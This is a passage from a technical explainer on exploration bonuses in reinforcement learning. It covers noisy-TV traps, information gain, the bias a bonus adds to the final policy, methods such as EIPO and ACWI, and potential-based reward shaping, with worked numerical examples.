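Go-Explore also addresses derailment, a separate problem that isn't caused by the changing bonus. Agents usually take some random actions to discover new things, and these can take them off a long route. If a route needs 50 correct actions and the agent acts at random on 5% of its steps, it completes the route without a random action only about 8% of the time.

A robot experiment in the 2020 paper suggests that derailment can be the more important of the two. Go-Explore reliably learned to make a simulated arm pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. A comparison agent with a count-based bonus used the same cells but never found a reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. In all 20 runs, the comparison agent discovered how to get both grippers around the object, but in 18 of them it did this less than about a tenth as often as it merely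 touched the object. The cells for grasping had some of the lowest counts, and therefore some of the largest bonuses. The agent could not repeat the actions needed to collect these bonuses, even though they had not run out. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that derailment was probably the main cause of the failure.

### How much of the trouble comes from the change itself?

The arithmetic of lagging estimates shows that a changing reward can mislead an agent, and the odd-and-even example shows that hidden state can make a good policy impossible. It is much less clear how often these effects are the reason an agent fails in practice. Each remedy also changes something else: separate value heads give the network an extra prediction task, SOFE provides a map, and Go-Explore's archive prevents derailment as well as detachment.

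Schäfer and colleagues tested bonuses that faded at different speeds, and their results offer some evidence that change is not the only problem. Slow fading disrupted training because a large bonus kept competing with the extrinsic reward, while fast fading ended exploration too soon. If change were the only problem, the slowest fading should have worked best. A bonus that never changed would not have solved the problem either, because an agent needs the bonus to last long enough to guide it and then fade.

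*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to other causes. It removed the extrinsic reward from Deep Sea and measured how much of the grid each agent covered. Random network distillation failed to cover it, which the paper attributes to a lack of "first-visit optimism", a reason to try an action the agent has never taken. An ordinary bonus, even a fixed one, arrives only after the agent has acted, so it cannot directly raise the value estimate of an untried action. The paper's method, which assigns bonuses to the value estimates, covered every grid in the test. A variant also encouraged first visits but covered less of the grid, probably because its bonuses faded too quickly.

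*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy to maximise intrinsic reward may be fundamentally inefficient when exploration is hard. It proposes exploring with a tree search guided by a measure of uncertainty, and only then training a policy on the successful routes. Because no policy is trained during the search, none has to adapt to a changing reward. But the search also avoids the other difficulties of training a policy, so its success would not show which difficulty mattered most.

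A more direct test would give two groups of agents the same map of visited places, but let the bonus change for one group and keep it fixed for the other. Even that test would measure only how well agents learn to maximise a bonus. Viteri and colleagues show that an agent can maximise some bonuses perfectly and still explore badly, because those bonuses reward the wrong things.

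## What should an exploration bonus pay for?

A designer is free to choose any exploration bonus, including one that pays for the wrong thing.

### The noisy television

The best-known bad choice is to reward the agent for its errors in predicting its next observation. In most places these errors shrink as the agent learns. A television showing static is an exception, because the next pattern of dots is always unpredictable. The bonus never fades, so the agent can keep collecting it by watching forever.

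Lidayan and colleagues built a small version of this trap, with eight positions in a row. The agent starts at the left end, and the only extrinsic reward is at the right end. At two positions near the start, a "watch TV" action sends the agent to one of those two positions at random. The agent's model predicts whichever outcome has been most frequent so far. It predicts every ordinary move correctly after one observation, but it is wrong about half the time when the agent watches TV. When the bonus had a large enough weight, the agent reliably settled on watching TV and collected almost no extrinsic reward.

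In their *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although after very long training the agent sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

The same thing can happen without a television. Burda and colleagues used a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. Its final average was 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

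### Uncertainty that experience can and cannot remove

Suppose two machines each show a 0 or a 1 when the agent presses a button. The steady machine always shows the same digit, but the agent doesn't know which. The coin machine tosses a fair coin every time. Before the first press, the agent's best prediction for either machine is 0.5, which will be off by 0.5 whichever digit appears. After one press, the agent can predict the steady machine perfectly, while its error on the coin machine stays at 0.5 forever.

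Uncertainty is epistemic if more experience can remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness that no amount of experience can remove. An exploration bonus should reward only epistemic uncertainty, but an agent cannot tell from a single prediction error which kind caused it.

A model's errors can also persist because it lacks information it needs, is too simple to represent the right answer, or fails to find that answer in training. Burda and colleagues point out that any of these can trap an agent in the same way as true randomness. For example, if a screen displays digits calculated by a formula that a network cannot learn, the network's errors will persist just as they would if the digits were random.

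### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. The bonus is then based on errors in predicting the features of an encoder like E3B's, which drops the static on a distant television because the static contains no information about the agent's actions. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the agent gets trapped again if it has a remote control, because its own actions then cause the static.

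In random network distillation, the agent predicts what a fixed, untrained network outputs for the current screen, instead of predicting what comes next. This target is deterministic, so randomness in the environment can't make it unpredictable. The method works if the television switches between a few pictures, because the agent soon becomes familiar with all of them. Lidayan and colleagues note that a television with an endless supply of new pictures would still keep the agent watching. They add that the method can overlook unfamiliar behaviour in familiar surroundings, such as a new way of moving between two well-known rooms.

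Experiments confirm that the problem remains. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent exploring a maze could watch a noisy television at any time, and random network distillation gave its largest bonuses for watching. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added random noise to the observations in one room of a maze. Agents with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode there as agents trained by a method based on reaching goals. However, the noise did little practical harm, lowering the success rate by about 11% with random network distillation and about 8% with the other method.

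**Learning progress.** Another remedy is to pay for the improvement in the model's predictions instead of their errors. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both kinds of reward in 1991. In the simplest version of learning progress, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compare with its alternatives, the model makes a prediction, trains on the outcome and then predicts the same outcome again. The bonus is the fall in error:

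i = (error before the update) − (error after the update)

Static should produce little reward, because the model cannot learn it. Bhaskara and Wang object that this measure is noisy, since it relies on a single outcome. The measure can also reward updates that don't make the next outcome easier to predict. Suppose that after each press, the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the digit it just observed. If the coin machine shows a 1, the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.55, the error on that outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the agent receives a reward of 0.05. But the next toss is no easier to predict. The agent keeps receiving about 0.05 per press from the coin machine for as long as the model learns at this rate, while its reward from the steady machine fades to zero.

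Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by measuring progress on observations the model has not yet trained on. A second network learns what error to expect from the model's previous version for a given observation and action. The bonus is this expected error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. For the coin machine, the two are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In their experiments with added noise, agents with this bonus explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with competing bonuses. The method needs a second network and a store of past errors, and it gives no bonus until the store is full.

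Bhaskara and Wang take a different route. They start from the total improvement across everything the agent has observed so far, since learning about one thing can make a model worse at another. If these improvements are added up over the whole of training without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel. Each observation contributes its error when the agent made it, minus the error the model would make on it at the end of training. The bonus for a step is therefore

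i = (current error) − (final error)

For the steady machine this is at first 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and for the coin machine it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Rewarding raw prediction error amounts to assuming that the final error is always zero.

The agent doesn't know the final error, so a network called the critic estimates it. The critic has to learn only how hard something is to predict, which should be easier than predicting it. But it trains on the model's errors just after each update, and while the model is still learning, these are poor estimates of the final errors. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random outcomes, the method produced a more accurate model than prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation, and produced it faster. Bhaskara and Wang deliberately kept the test simple, so it doesn't show how well the critic would work with images.

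**Information gain.** The most principled remedy is to track the agent's beliefs about how its environment works and pay for the reduction in uncertainty:

information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

H is entropy, measured here in bits. For the steady machine, the agent starts with two equally likely possibilities, an entropy of 1 bit. One press reduces this to zero, so the gain is 1 bit. If the agent already knows that the other machine tosses a fair coin, pressing its button doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so the bonus is zero. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that bonuses of this type fall to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment.

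The agent's beliefs are hard to compute because they include a probability for every way its environment might work. These probabilities can't be calculated exactly for a large neural network, so designers approximate them, for example by training several networks and treating their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Bhaskara and Wang note that this takes much more computation than using one model.

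### The value of information and the value of position

A bonus for information gain may reward an agent for learning useless facts, even if the gain is measured perfectly. For example, an agent whose task is to find the exit of a library could earn the bonus by memorising the catalogue. Lidayan and colleagues use the extrinsic reward to determine which information is worth having.

In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. There is a bush nearby. With probability 0.1 it has better food, worth 150 per meal, and otherwise it has none. Moving between the plants costs 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected returns are:

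- Eat the weed forever: 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420
- Go to the bush and stay there whatever happens: 280
- Go to the bush, try it, and return to the weed if there is no food: 600

Trying the bush is the best choice, but many learning algorithms would miss it because they estimate the value of following a fixed policy, as if the agent would learn nothing more along the way. They compare 420 with 280, so the agent stays on the weed. A bonus for trying the bush can make up for the value of learning that these estimates leave out.

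Lidayan and colleagues define this value precisely. Let V(s, h) be the best expected extrinsic return for an agent in state s with history h, and let h₀ be the history of an agent that has learned nothing yet. Then

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the value of information, the extra return the agent can expect from its present state because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, the return that an agent that had learned nothing could expect from the same state. Watching static lengthens the history but does not help the agent get more reward, so the value of information stays at zero. Standing next to a known goal has a high value of opportunity, even though the agent learns nothing by going there.

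The value of information can be negative when the news is bad. A caterpillar at the bush expects a return of 637 before it checks for food. Its best expected return falls to 394 if it finds none and rises to 3,000 if it finds some, so the average value of trying the bush is still positive.

Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses by which of the two values they are meant to signal. A bonus fails when its signal does not match the real value.

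| What the agent is paid for | Value it signals | When it misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | Information | Outcomes are random |
| Rarely visited states | Information | There are endless new states with nothing useful in them |
| Information gain | Information | Many facts are irrelevant to the task |
| Varied actions | Information | The weight is so large that the agent acts too randomly to get anywhere |
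| Avoiding surprises | Opportunity | Unpredictable places are safe |
| Scoring points during a race | Opportunity | Points do not decide who wins |

Avoiding surprises makes sense for a driverless taxi, since erratic traffic is dangerous. But if the measure of surprise includes the changing advertisements in Times Square, the taxi will make pointless detours around it.

Some bonuses signal both values. Empowerment, the agent's influence over what happens next, is high when the agent has many actions available and each has a predictable effect. Lidayan and colleagues interpret the variety of actions as a signal of information and the predictable effects as a warning about bad positions. This explains an earlier finding. Empowerment usually draws agents to open spaces, but agents walled themselves into a small corner when lava was flowing towards them, because being engulfed would have left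 them with no influence over anything.

The classification explains known failures well, but it is harder to use in advance. Both values depend on which environments the agent might face and how likely each one is, and a designer can rarely write that down.

Simulations also suggest that no single bonus is best everywhere. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in many small artificial environments. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering every state and for building an accurate model, while a bonus for rarely visited states was best for visiting all states evenly. The ranking of the six rewards depended heavily on the structure of the environment. Combining information gain with the bonus for rarely visited states came close to the best result on all three measures and also did very well at collecting extrinsic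 reward.

### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues study what a bonus rewards without assuming any particular task. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice:

- **Inspect.** The machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Its display then stays off.
- **Play.** The machine reveals nothing about the alarm, but its display stays on. Each button press produces a digit that the agent controls and a colour chosen by a coin toss. The agent already knows these rules.

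The agent can hear the alarm in either case.

Inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. Viteri and colleagues compare the two by asking whether an agent that made one choice could fake the record of the other. An agent that inspected could fake a play record by copying down what it heard from the alarm and tossing coins to invent the display's output. The result would be indistinguishable from a real record. An agent that played couldn't fake an inspection record, because after any period of silence it still can't tell whether the alarm will ring later or never. It could only guess what inspection would have shown, and in at least one possible world it would be wrong at least half the time.

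Several well-known bonuses nevertheless lead a perfect maximiser to play:

- **Counts.** After inspection the display always gives the same reading, so almost everything the agent observes soon becomes familiar. Over 64 steps with a bonus of 1/√(n + 1), an agent that inspects earns at most about 16. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the same button earns about 24 on average. For 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.
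- **Surprise.** A common measure of surprise is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. Each coin toss on the display earns 1 bit of this, although the agent knows that the coin is fair. Every maximising policy skips inspection, whatever the discount factor.
- **Empowerment.** The agent controls the digit while the display is on, which is worth 1 bit at every display step. After inspection, its influence is zero.

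In a separate example, one action reveals an unknown fact and another leads to one of two states at random. The agent is rewarded for varied actions and outcomes. The best policy chooses the informative action only a third of the time, because the random action gets extra reward for its unpredictable result.

### Why information gain chooses inspection

Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 that it rings at the second, and so on. The entropy of these beliefs is 2 bits, which is all the information there is to gain.

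Inspection gives 1 bit immediately, because it answers a question with two equally likely answers. Listening to the alarm provides the other bit over time. An agent that plays gets both bits only by listening. With a discount factor of 0.9, inspecting earns about 1.68 bits and playing about 1.27. Inspecting earns more for every discount factor below 1, because it provides information earlier.

Without discounting, inspecting and playing have the same total expected gain of 2 bits. An agent that plays will eventually hear the alarm if it rings, and the longer the silence lasts, the more confident the agent becomes that the alarm will never ring. A designer who drops the discount factor to value the distant future fully would therefore remove the agent's reason to inspect.

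Whether this tie is a real failure depends on how one weighs unlikely cases. After 20 silent opportunities, an agent that chose to play would put the chance of a later alarm at about one in a million, so for most practical purposes it would already know the answer. The comparison by Viteri and colleagues still counts the remaining doubt as a full failure, because it requires a record to be good enough in every possible world, not just on average.

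The tie also requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, total information gain without discounting is always higher for a strictly more informative policy.

### Three facts in stages or four at once

Other ways of measuring a change in belief can go wrong even when there are few possible worlds. In another example, four yes-or-no facts are unknown, so there are sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four facts at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and the agent never learns the fourth.

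One possible reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the sixteen worlds. Learning one fact rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, for a total change of 1. An agent that learns three facts one at a time therefore earns 3. An agent that learns all four at once earns less, even though it learns more, because fifteen worlds fall from 1/16 to zero and one rises from 1/16 to 1, for a total of 15/8, or about 1.88.

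The table gives the undiscounted totals for four such rewards. The Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

| Reward for a change in belief | Three facts in stages | Four facts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 3 | 4 |
| Squared change | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Hellinger | 1.76 | 1.50 |
| Absolute change | 3 | 1.88 |

On average, total information gain and total squared change depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and the end, so splitting the learning into stages adds nothing to either. The Hellinger and absolute rewards also depend on the beliefs in between, and both still favour the three stages when the discount factor is 0.9 or higher.

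On the alarm machine, however, the Hellinger and absolute rewards lead the agent to inspect, with or without discounting. A designer who tested them only on this machine would conclude that they are better than information gain.

Rewards for progress can fail too. Schmidhuber later proposed rewarding an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its past observations. Viteri and colleagues consider a machine with two buttons, one that reveals an unknown fact about the world and one that shows the result of a coin toss. Whichever button the agent presses first, the machine then repeats the same digit forever. The two buttons therefore produce equally compressible records, so the length of the description does not show which record is informative. For any compressor chosen before the buttons are wired, there is a wiring in which pressing the uninformative button first is among the best policies.

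### A score that always rewards better exploration

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score without these faults. It uses an infinite list of experiments that an agent could perform in its environment and gives each a weight. For each experiment, it measures how badly the agent's record would substitute for the result. The score is 1 minus the weighted sum of these errors. A strictly more informative policy gets a higher score in any set of possible worlds.

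Viteri and colleagues prove that no algorithm can accurately calculate this score for every policy a computer could follow, even with only two simple possible worlds. Some environments also make complete exploration impossible, and the score can't change that. For example, if an agent can read only one of two hidden facts, the designer's choice of weights decides which fact matters more.

Viteri and colleagues also tried a version that a computer can evaluate, restricted to three-step policies in 22 small sets of worlds. They judged each policy by how well its record could substitute for four-step experiments. The new score did better than the squared-change reward in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. But the researchers designed the presentation and controls after inspecting these cases, and an earlier benchmark of theirs had produced no wins over the squared-change reward.

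All of these results are about policies that maximise a reward perfectly, but real agents learn by trial and error and may never find one. They may also gather useful information during training that their final policy would not collect. For example, an agent trained on many copies of the alarm machine might inspect some of them before it settled on playing. The examples therefore show which policies maximise a bonus, but not how often trained agents would learn them.

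## Does the bonus alter what the agent ends up doing?

An agent that learns from e + βi becomes good at collecting the sum of the two rewards. Whether it also becomes good at the task depends partly on how large the bonus still is when training ends.

Suppose an agent can reach an exit with a reward of 1 in three steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this route has an extrinsic return of 0.81. A detour through a side room takes five steps, so its extrinsic return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The only bonus is a weighted bonus, βi, of 0.2, which the agent receives when it enters the side room on the second step. Discounted, this adds 0.18 and brings the detour's total to about 0.84. The policy that maximizes the sum therefore takes the detour every time, which lowers the extrinsic return by 19%.

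The detour gives a higher total return than the direct route only while the weighted bonus is above 0.171. With a smaller bonus, the direct route would remain best even if the bonus lasted forever. But to choose a safe size, the designer needs to know how much extrinsic return separates the best policy from the others, and designers rarely know this before training. Switching the bonus off after training doesn't help, because the agent has learned the detour and will keep taking it until further training changes its policy.

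### Bonuses that fade, last or fade too late

The table shows three versions of the side room's bonus for an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes and always takes the route with the higher total at that moment.

| Weighted bonus on the nth visit | When the agent stops taking the detour | Route at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | After 34 visits | Direct |
| 0.2 | Never | Detour |
| 10/√n | After 3,419 visits | Detour |

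The bonus of 10/√n fades to zero, so an agent with unlimited time would end up on the direct route. But a bonus ten times larger takes a hundred times as long to shrink to a given size, so this agent is still taking the detour when its training ends.

Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a serious problem when experience is scarce. They point out that the theory calls for larger bonuses than designers commonly use. The theory also rules out fading the bonus as fast as 1/n, which would end the detours after five visits, so the slower fading that protects exploration also prolongs the bias.

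The bias appeared in an experiment on a 40 by 40 grid with one goal. Each agent started with 20 recorded episodes from a skilled policy, so it had little need to explore. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route, while an agent trained on the sum of the extrinsic reward and the bonus kept exploring.

Like Decoupled RL, their remedy, DEEP, trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, but its exploration policy learns from the bonus alone. To choose an action, the agent draws several candidates from the task policy and favours those that the exploration policy also rates highly. On the grid, the DEEP agent explored more during training than the summed-reward agent, yet its task policy learned as quickly as the agent without a bonus. In simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, exploration without a bonus needed several times as much experience as DEEP.

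### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that the bonus had a lasting effect on their random network distillation agents. Once an agent had collected all the extrinsic rewards it could reliably get, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in the game Pitfall!.

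They suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has little experience of them compared with safe ones. The predictor network therefore keeps making errors there, and the bonus stays high. This is consistent with a recording of one episode, in which the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. However, it also jumped when the agent picked up an object.

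*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the behaviour as a version of the noisy television problem. Unlike static, which never becomes predictable, the screens around a skull might lose their novelty if the agent spent enough time there, so the bonus may be fading very slowly. Burda and colleagues did not measure how much the dancing lowered the agent's score, but the loss may have been small, because the dancing began after the agent had collected all the rewards it had learned to get.

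The bonus conflicts with the score more clearly in Kaboom!, where the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* reports that a bonus for prediction errors is high during these flashes, so it rewards the agent for dying.

### Results across 60 Atari games

Researchers had often tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then tested them on a few similar games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested whether the benefits extend to the full set of 60 Atari games. They paired the same learning algorithm, an improved deep Q-network called Rainbow, with each of four bonuses: two kinds of pseudo-count, random network distillation (RND), and a prediction-error bonus called the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM).

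They compared these with two methods that use no bonus. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value but acts at random on a small share of its steps. A noisy network adds adjustable random noise to the agent's weights. The table gives scores for six of the games after 200 million frames. The first three are hard to explore and have sparse rewards, and the last three are easy to explore.

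| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | Noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 9,719 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 12,133 | 2,675 | 9,556 |

The bonuses greatly raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge. In the other hard games, agents with bonuses scored about the same as agents using ε-greedy exploration, or lower. Over all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly as much, and the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse overall. Only the noisy network clearly improved on ε-greedy exploration. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, the 2019 version of the study, says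 that bonuses "typically hurt performance" on easier games.

Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. The first was that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the agents explore too much. Retuning the pseudo-count and RND agents on five other games raised scores on those games but did not help on other easy ones. The second was that the agents needed more time. Training for a billion frames led to similar conclusions, and among the hard games only RND on Montezuma's Revenge clearly benefited. The extra training should have helped more if the only problem had been that the bonuses faded too late.

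Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of an exploration bonus. It stores its experience and replays the most instructive parts more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus for repeating it. In Venture, Rainbow scored 1,592 with ε-greedy exploration. Burda and colleagues' PPO agent scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND.

These scores show that a bonus can be useless or harmful, but they don't show why. A low score could mean that the agent pursued novelty at the expense of points, or that the changing reward slowed its learning. Taïga and colleagues also tested the RND bonus without the separate value estimates and other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used with it.

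### EIPO: a bonus with a constraint

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues try to keep the benefit of a bonus and remove its bias. Their method is called EIPO, for extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization. It starts from this problem:

maximise J(e + βi), subject to J(e) = J*(e)

J is a policy's expected return from the reward in brackets, and J*(e) is the highest extrinsic return any policy can achieve. In the side-room example, the constraint rules out the detour however large the bonus is. The bonus can only affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task.

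The difficulty is that nobody knows J*(e) in advance. EIPO therefore replaces the strict rule with a penalty for falling short, whose size depends on a multiplier, α:

J(e + βi) + α[J(e) − J*(e)]

J*(e) does not depend on what the agent does, so for a given α the agent can train on the reward (1 + α)e + βi. A larger α reduces the bonus's weight relative to the extrinsic reward. With the lasting bonus of 0.2, the direct route becomes the best policy once α exceeds 0.17.

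The algorithm adjusts α during training and uses a second policy as a stand-in for the unknown best one:

1. Set up a mixed policy, which learns from both rewards, and an extrinsic policy, which aims only at the task. Start with α at 0.5.
2. Let the mixed policy act, and train the extrinsic policy on the resulting experience.
3. When progress stops, let the extrinsic policy act and train the mixed policy on that experience.
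4. When progress stops again, compare the extrinsic returns of the two policies. If the mixed policy earns less, raise α. If it earns more, lower α.
5. Return to step 2.

The bonus loses weight when exploring reduces extrinsic reward and gains weight when the mixed policy does better at the task than the extrinsic policy.

Chen and colleagues first tried this in a small game with a goal at the top of the map and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appeared in new places in the corridor each episode, so it always looked novel. An agent with a fixed-weight RND bonus was drawn to the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus, while EIPO did best. Its α fell while the agent was still looking for the goal, levelled off when the agent found it, and later rose.

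### EIPO's results and limits

Chen and colleagues then ran EIPO on 61 Atari games, using PPO as the learning algorithm and RND as the bonus, with at least five runs per game. They compared EIPO with PPO alone and with several other ways of adding the bonus: a fixed weight, a fixed weight with rescaled extrinsic rewards, a weight that shrinks on a schedule, and a version of Decoupled RL.

The main measure is how often one method scores higher than another when a single run of each is compared on the same game, with ties counted as half. It ignores the size of each win. Fixed-weight RND beat PPO alone in 49% of these pairings, which is no better than chance. EIPO beat PPO alone in 65% and the shrinking-weight method in 59%.

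The average scores for individual games are more mixed:

| Game | No bonus | RND, fixed weight | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 50,798 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 4,929 |
| Double Dunk | −1.3 | 18.0 | −1.9 |

EIPO avoided the harm the fixed bonus did in James Bond and kept the bonus's benefit in Montezuma's Revenge, but it lost the benefit entirely in Gopher and Double Dunk.

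The harm from a bonus also depends on the learning algorithm. In James Bond, RND cut PPO's score by 70%, but in the benchmark by Taïga and colleagues it slightly raised Rainbow's. In Chopper Command, RND drastically lowered Rainbow's score and slightly raised PPO's. A designer therefore can't tell from the game alone whether a bonus will distract the agent.

EIPO's constraint is exact in theory, but the algorithm only approximates it. It compares the mixed policy with the current extrinsic policy, which may be far from the best. If both are equally bad at the task, the comparison won't show a problem. EIPO also estimates each policy's return from the other's experience, which works only when the two behave similarly. Forbes and colleagues note that EIPO has no theoretical guarantee of leaving the best policies unchanged.

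The weight of the bonus relative to the extrinsic reward is β/(1 + α), which never quite reaches zero. Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the prediction-error bonus ICM and kept the same settings. EIPO reduced the harm from the bonus in Kaboom!, but did poorly in the racing game Enduro because it could not turn the bonus off completely.

### Choosing β by hand

The usual alternative is to try several values of β and keep the best, which depends heavily on the bonus. When Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, the best weights ranged from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for one of the pseudo-counts, partly because the bonuses differ in size. The best weight also depends on the game. For the other pseudo-count, it was five times smaller on the second set of games.

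Chen and colleagues tried five weights for the RND bonus in each of six games, ranging from negligible to dominant. No rule for setting the weight worked in every game. Making the two rewards about equal in size greatly improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge. EIPO did better than RND even when RND used the best of the five weights for each game.

They conclude that the weight needs to change during training, since otherwise a good constant would have been enough. In most games α rose over time, so the bonus counted for less. A schedule that shrinks the bonus can imitate this, and it did better than a fixed weight. But in some games α fell late in training. In Carnival, for example, the score jumped when α fell, and a shrinking schedule would have reduced exploration just when the agent needed more of it.

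A single β can also be too small in one place and too large in another. The last room of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, each usable once, so the agent must save keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them brings immediate points. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points. Raising β would increase that bonus, but it would also increase the bonus for dancing with skulls.

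### Letting β adapt

Some recent methods adjust the size of the bonus but leave the designer to tune its weight, β. *Adventurer* (2025), for example, shifts the bonus so that its average follows the average extrinsic reward, and divides it by its own standard deviation. This keeps the two rewards on a similar scale. Like the rescaling that Burda and colleagues use, it can also keep the bonus from fading.

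*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* describes ACWI, a method in which a small network sets the weight of the bonus in each state, between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the extrinsic return that follows, so the bonus grows in states that tend to lead to success and shrinks elsewhere. A penalty discourages weights far from 1.

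The experimenters compared ACWI with five fixed weights, and with no bonus, on five small grid tasks. In four of them, where agents occasionally found the extrinsic reward, agents learned faster with ACWI and their results varied less between runs. These were the main benefits, rather than a higher final score. In two tasks where the experimenters examined the weights, most had fallen close to the minimum of 0.1 by the end of training, so the bonus was small but still present. ACWI has no guarantee about the final policy.

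*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) applies EIPO's idea to rewards that people write by hand as hints about a task. It balances these hints against the task's own reward to try to improve on policies trained with the hints. In robotic tasks, the method usually did better than ordinary PPO training, even when experts had carefully engineered the hints. Like EIPO, it isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

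ACWI had no clear advantage in the fifth grid task, a large empty room where the agent almost never found the goal early in training. Nearly every extrinsic return was zero, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with and the weights stayed near their starting value. EIPO's comparison has the same weakness, because two policies that have never scored have equal extrinsic returns. Both methods need some extrinsic reward to measure whether the bonus is helping, so until the first success the agent depends largely on the weight the designer chose.

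## Can a bonus be built that leaves the best behaviour unchanged?

EIPO and ACWI limit the harm a bonus can do, but neither guarantees that the best policy for the combined reward is also the best policy for the task. Some added rewards, called optimality-preserving, leave the set of best policies the same as under the extrinsic reward alone. Most of them work by subtracting later whatever they added earlier.

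### The circling bicycle

The basic theorem comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a bicycle on a short road. The road has four positions, and the goal lies beyond the fourth. Each move along the road gives −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 for every move forward along the road. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. The agent can repeat this forever, so it gets more reward by never reaching the goal.

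In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The designer can fix this by subtracting, when the agent moves back, exactly what the bonus added when it moved forward. To do this, the designer gives each position a score, called its potential. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The bonus for each move is the change in potential. Going forward and back adds 3 and then subtracts 3, so the round trip still lowers the total reward by 2, as it did in the original task. Every route from the start to the goal earns a total bonus of exactly 9, however much the agent wanders.

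### Why the potentials cancel

With discounting, the added reward for a move from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

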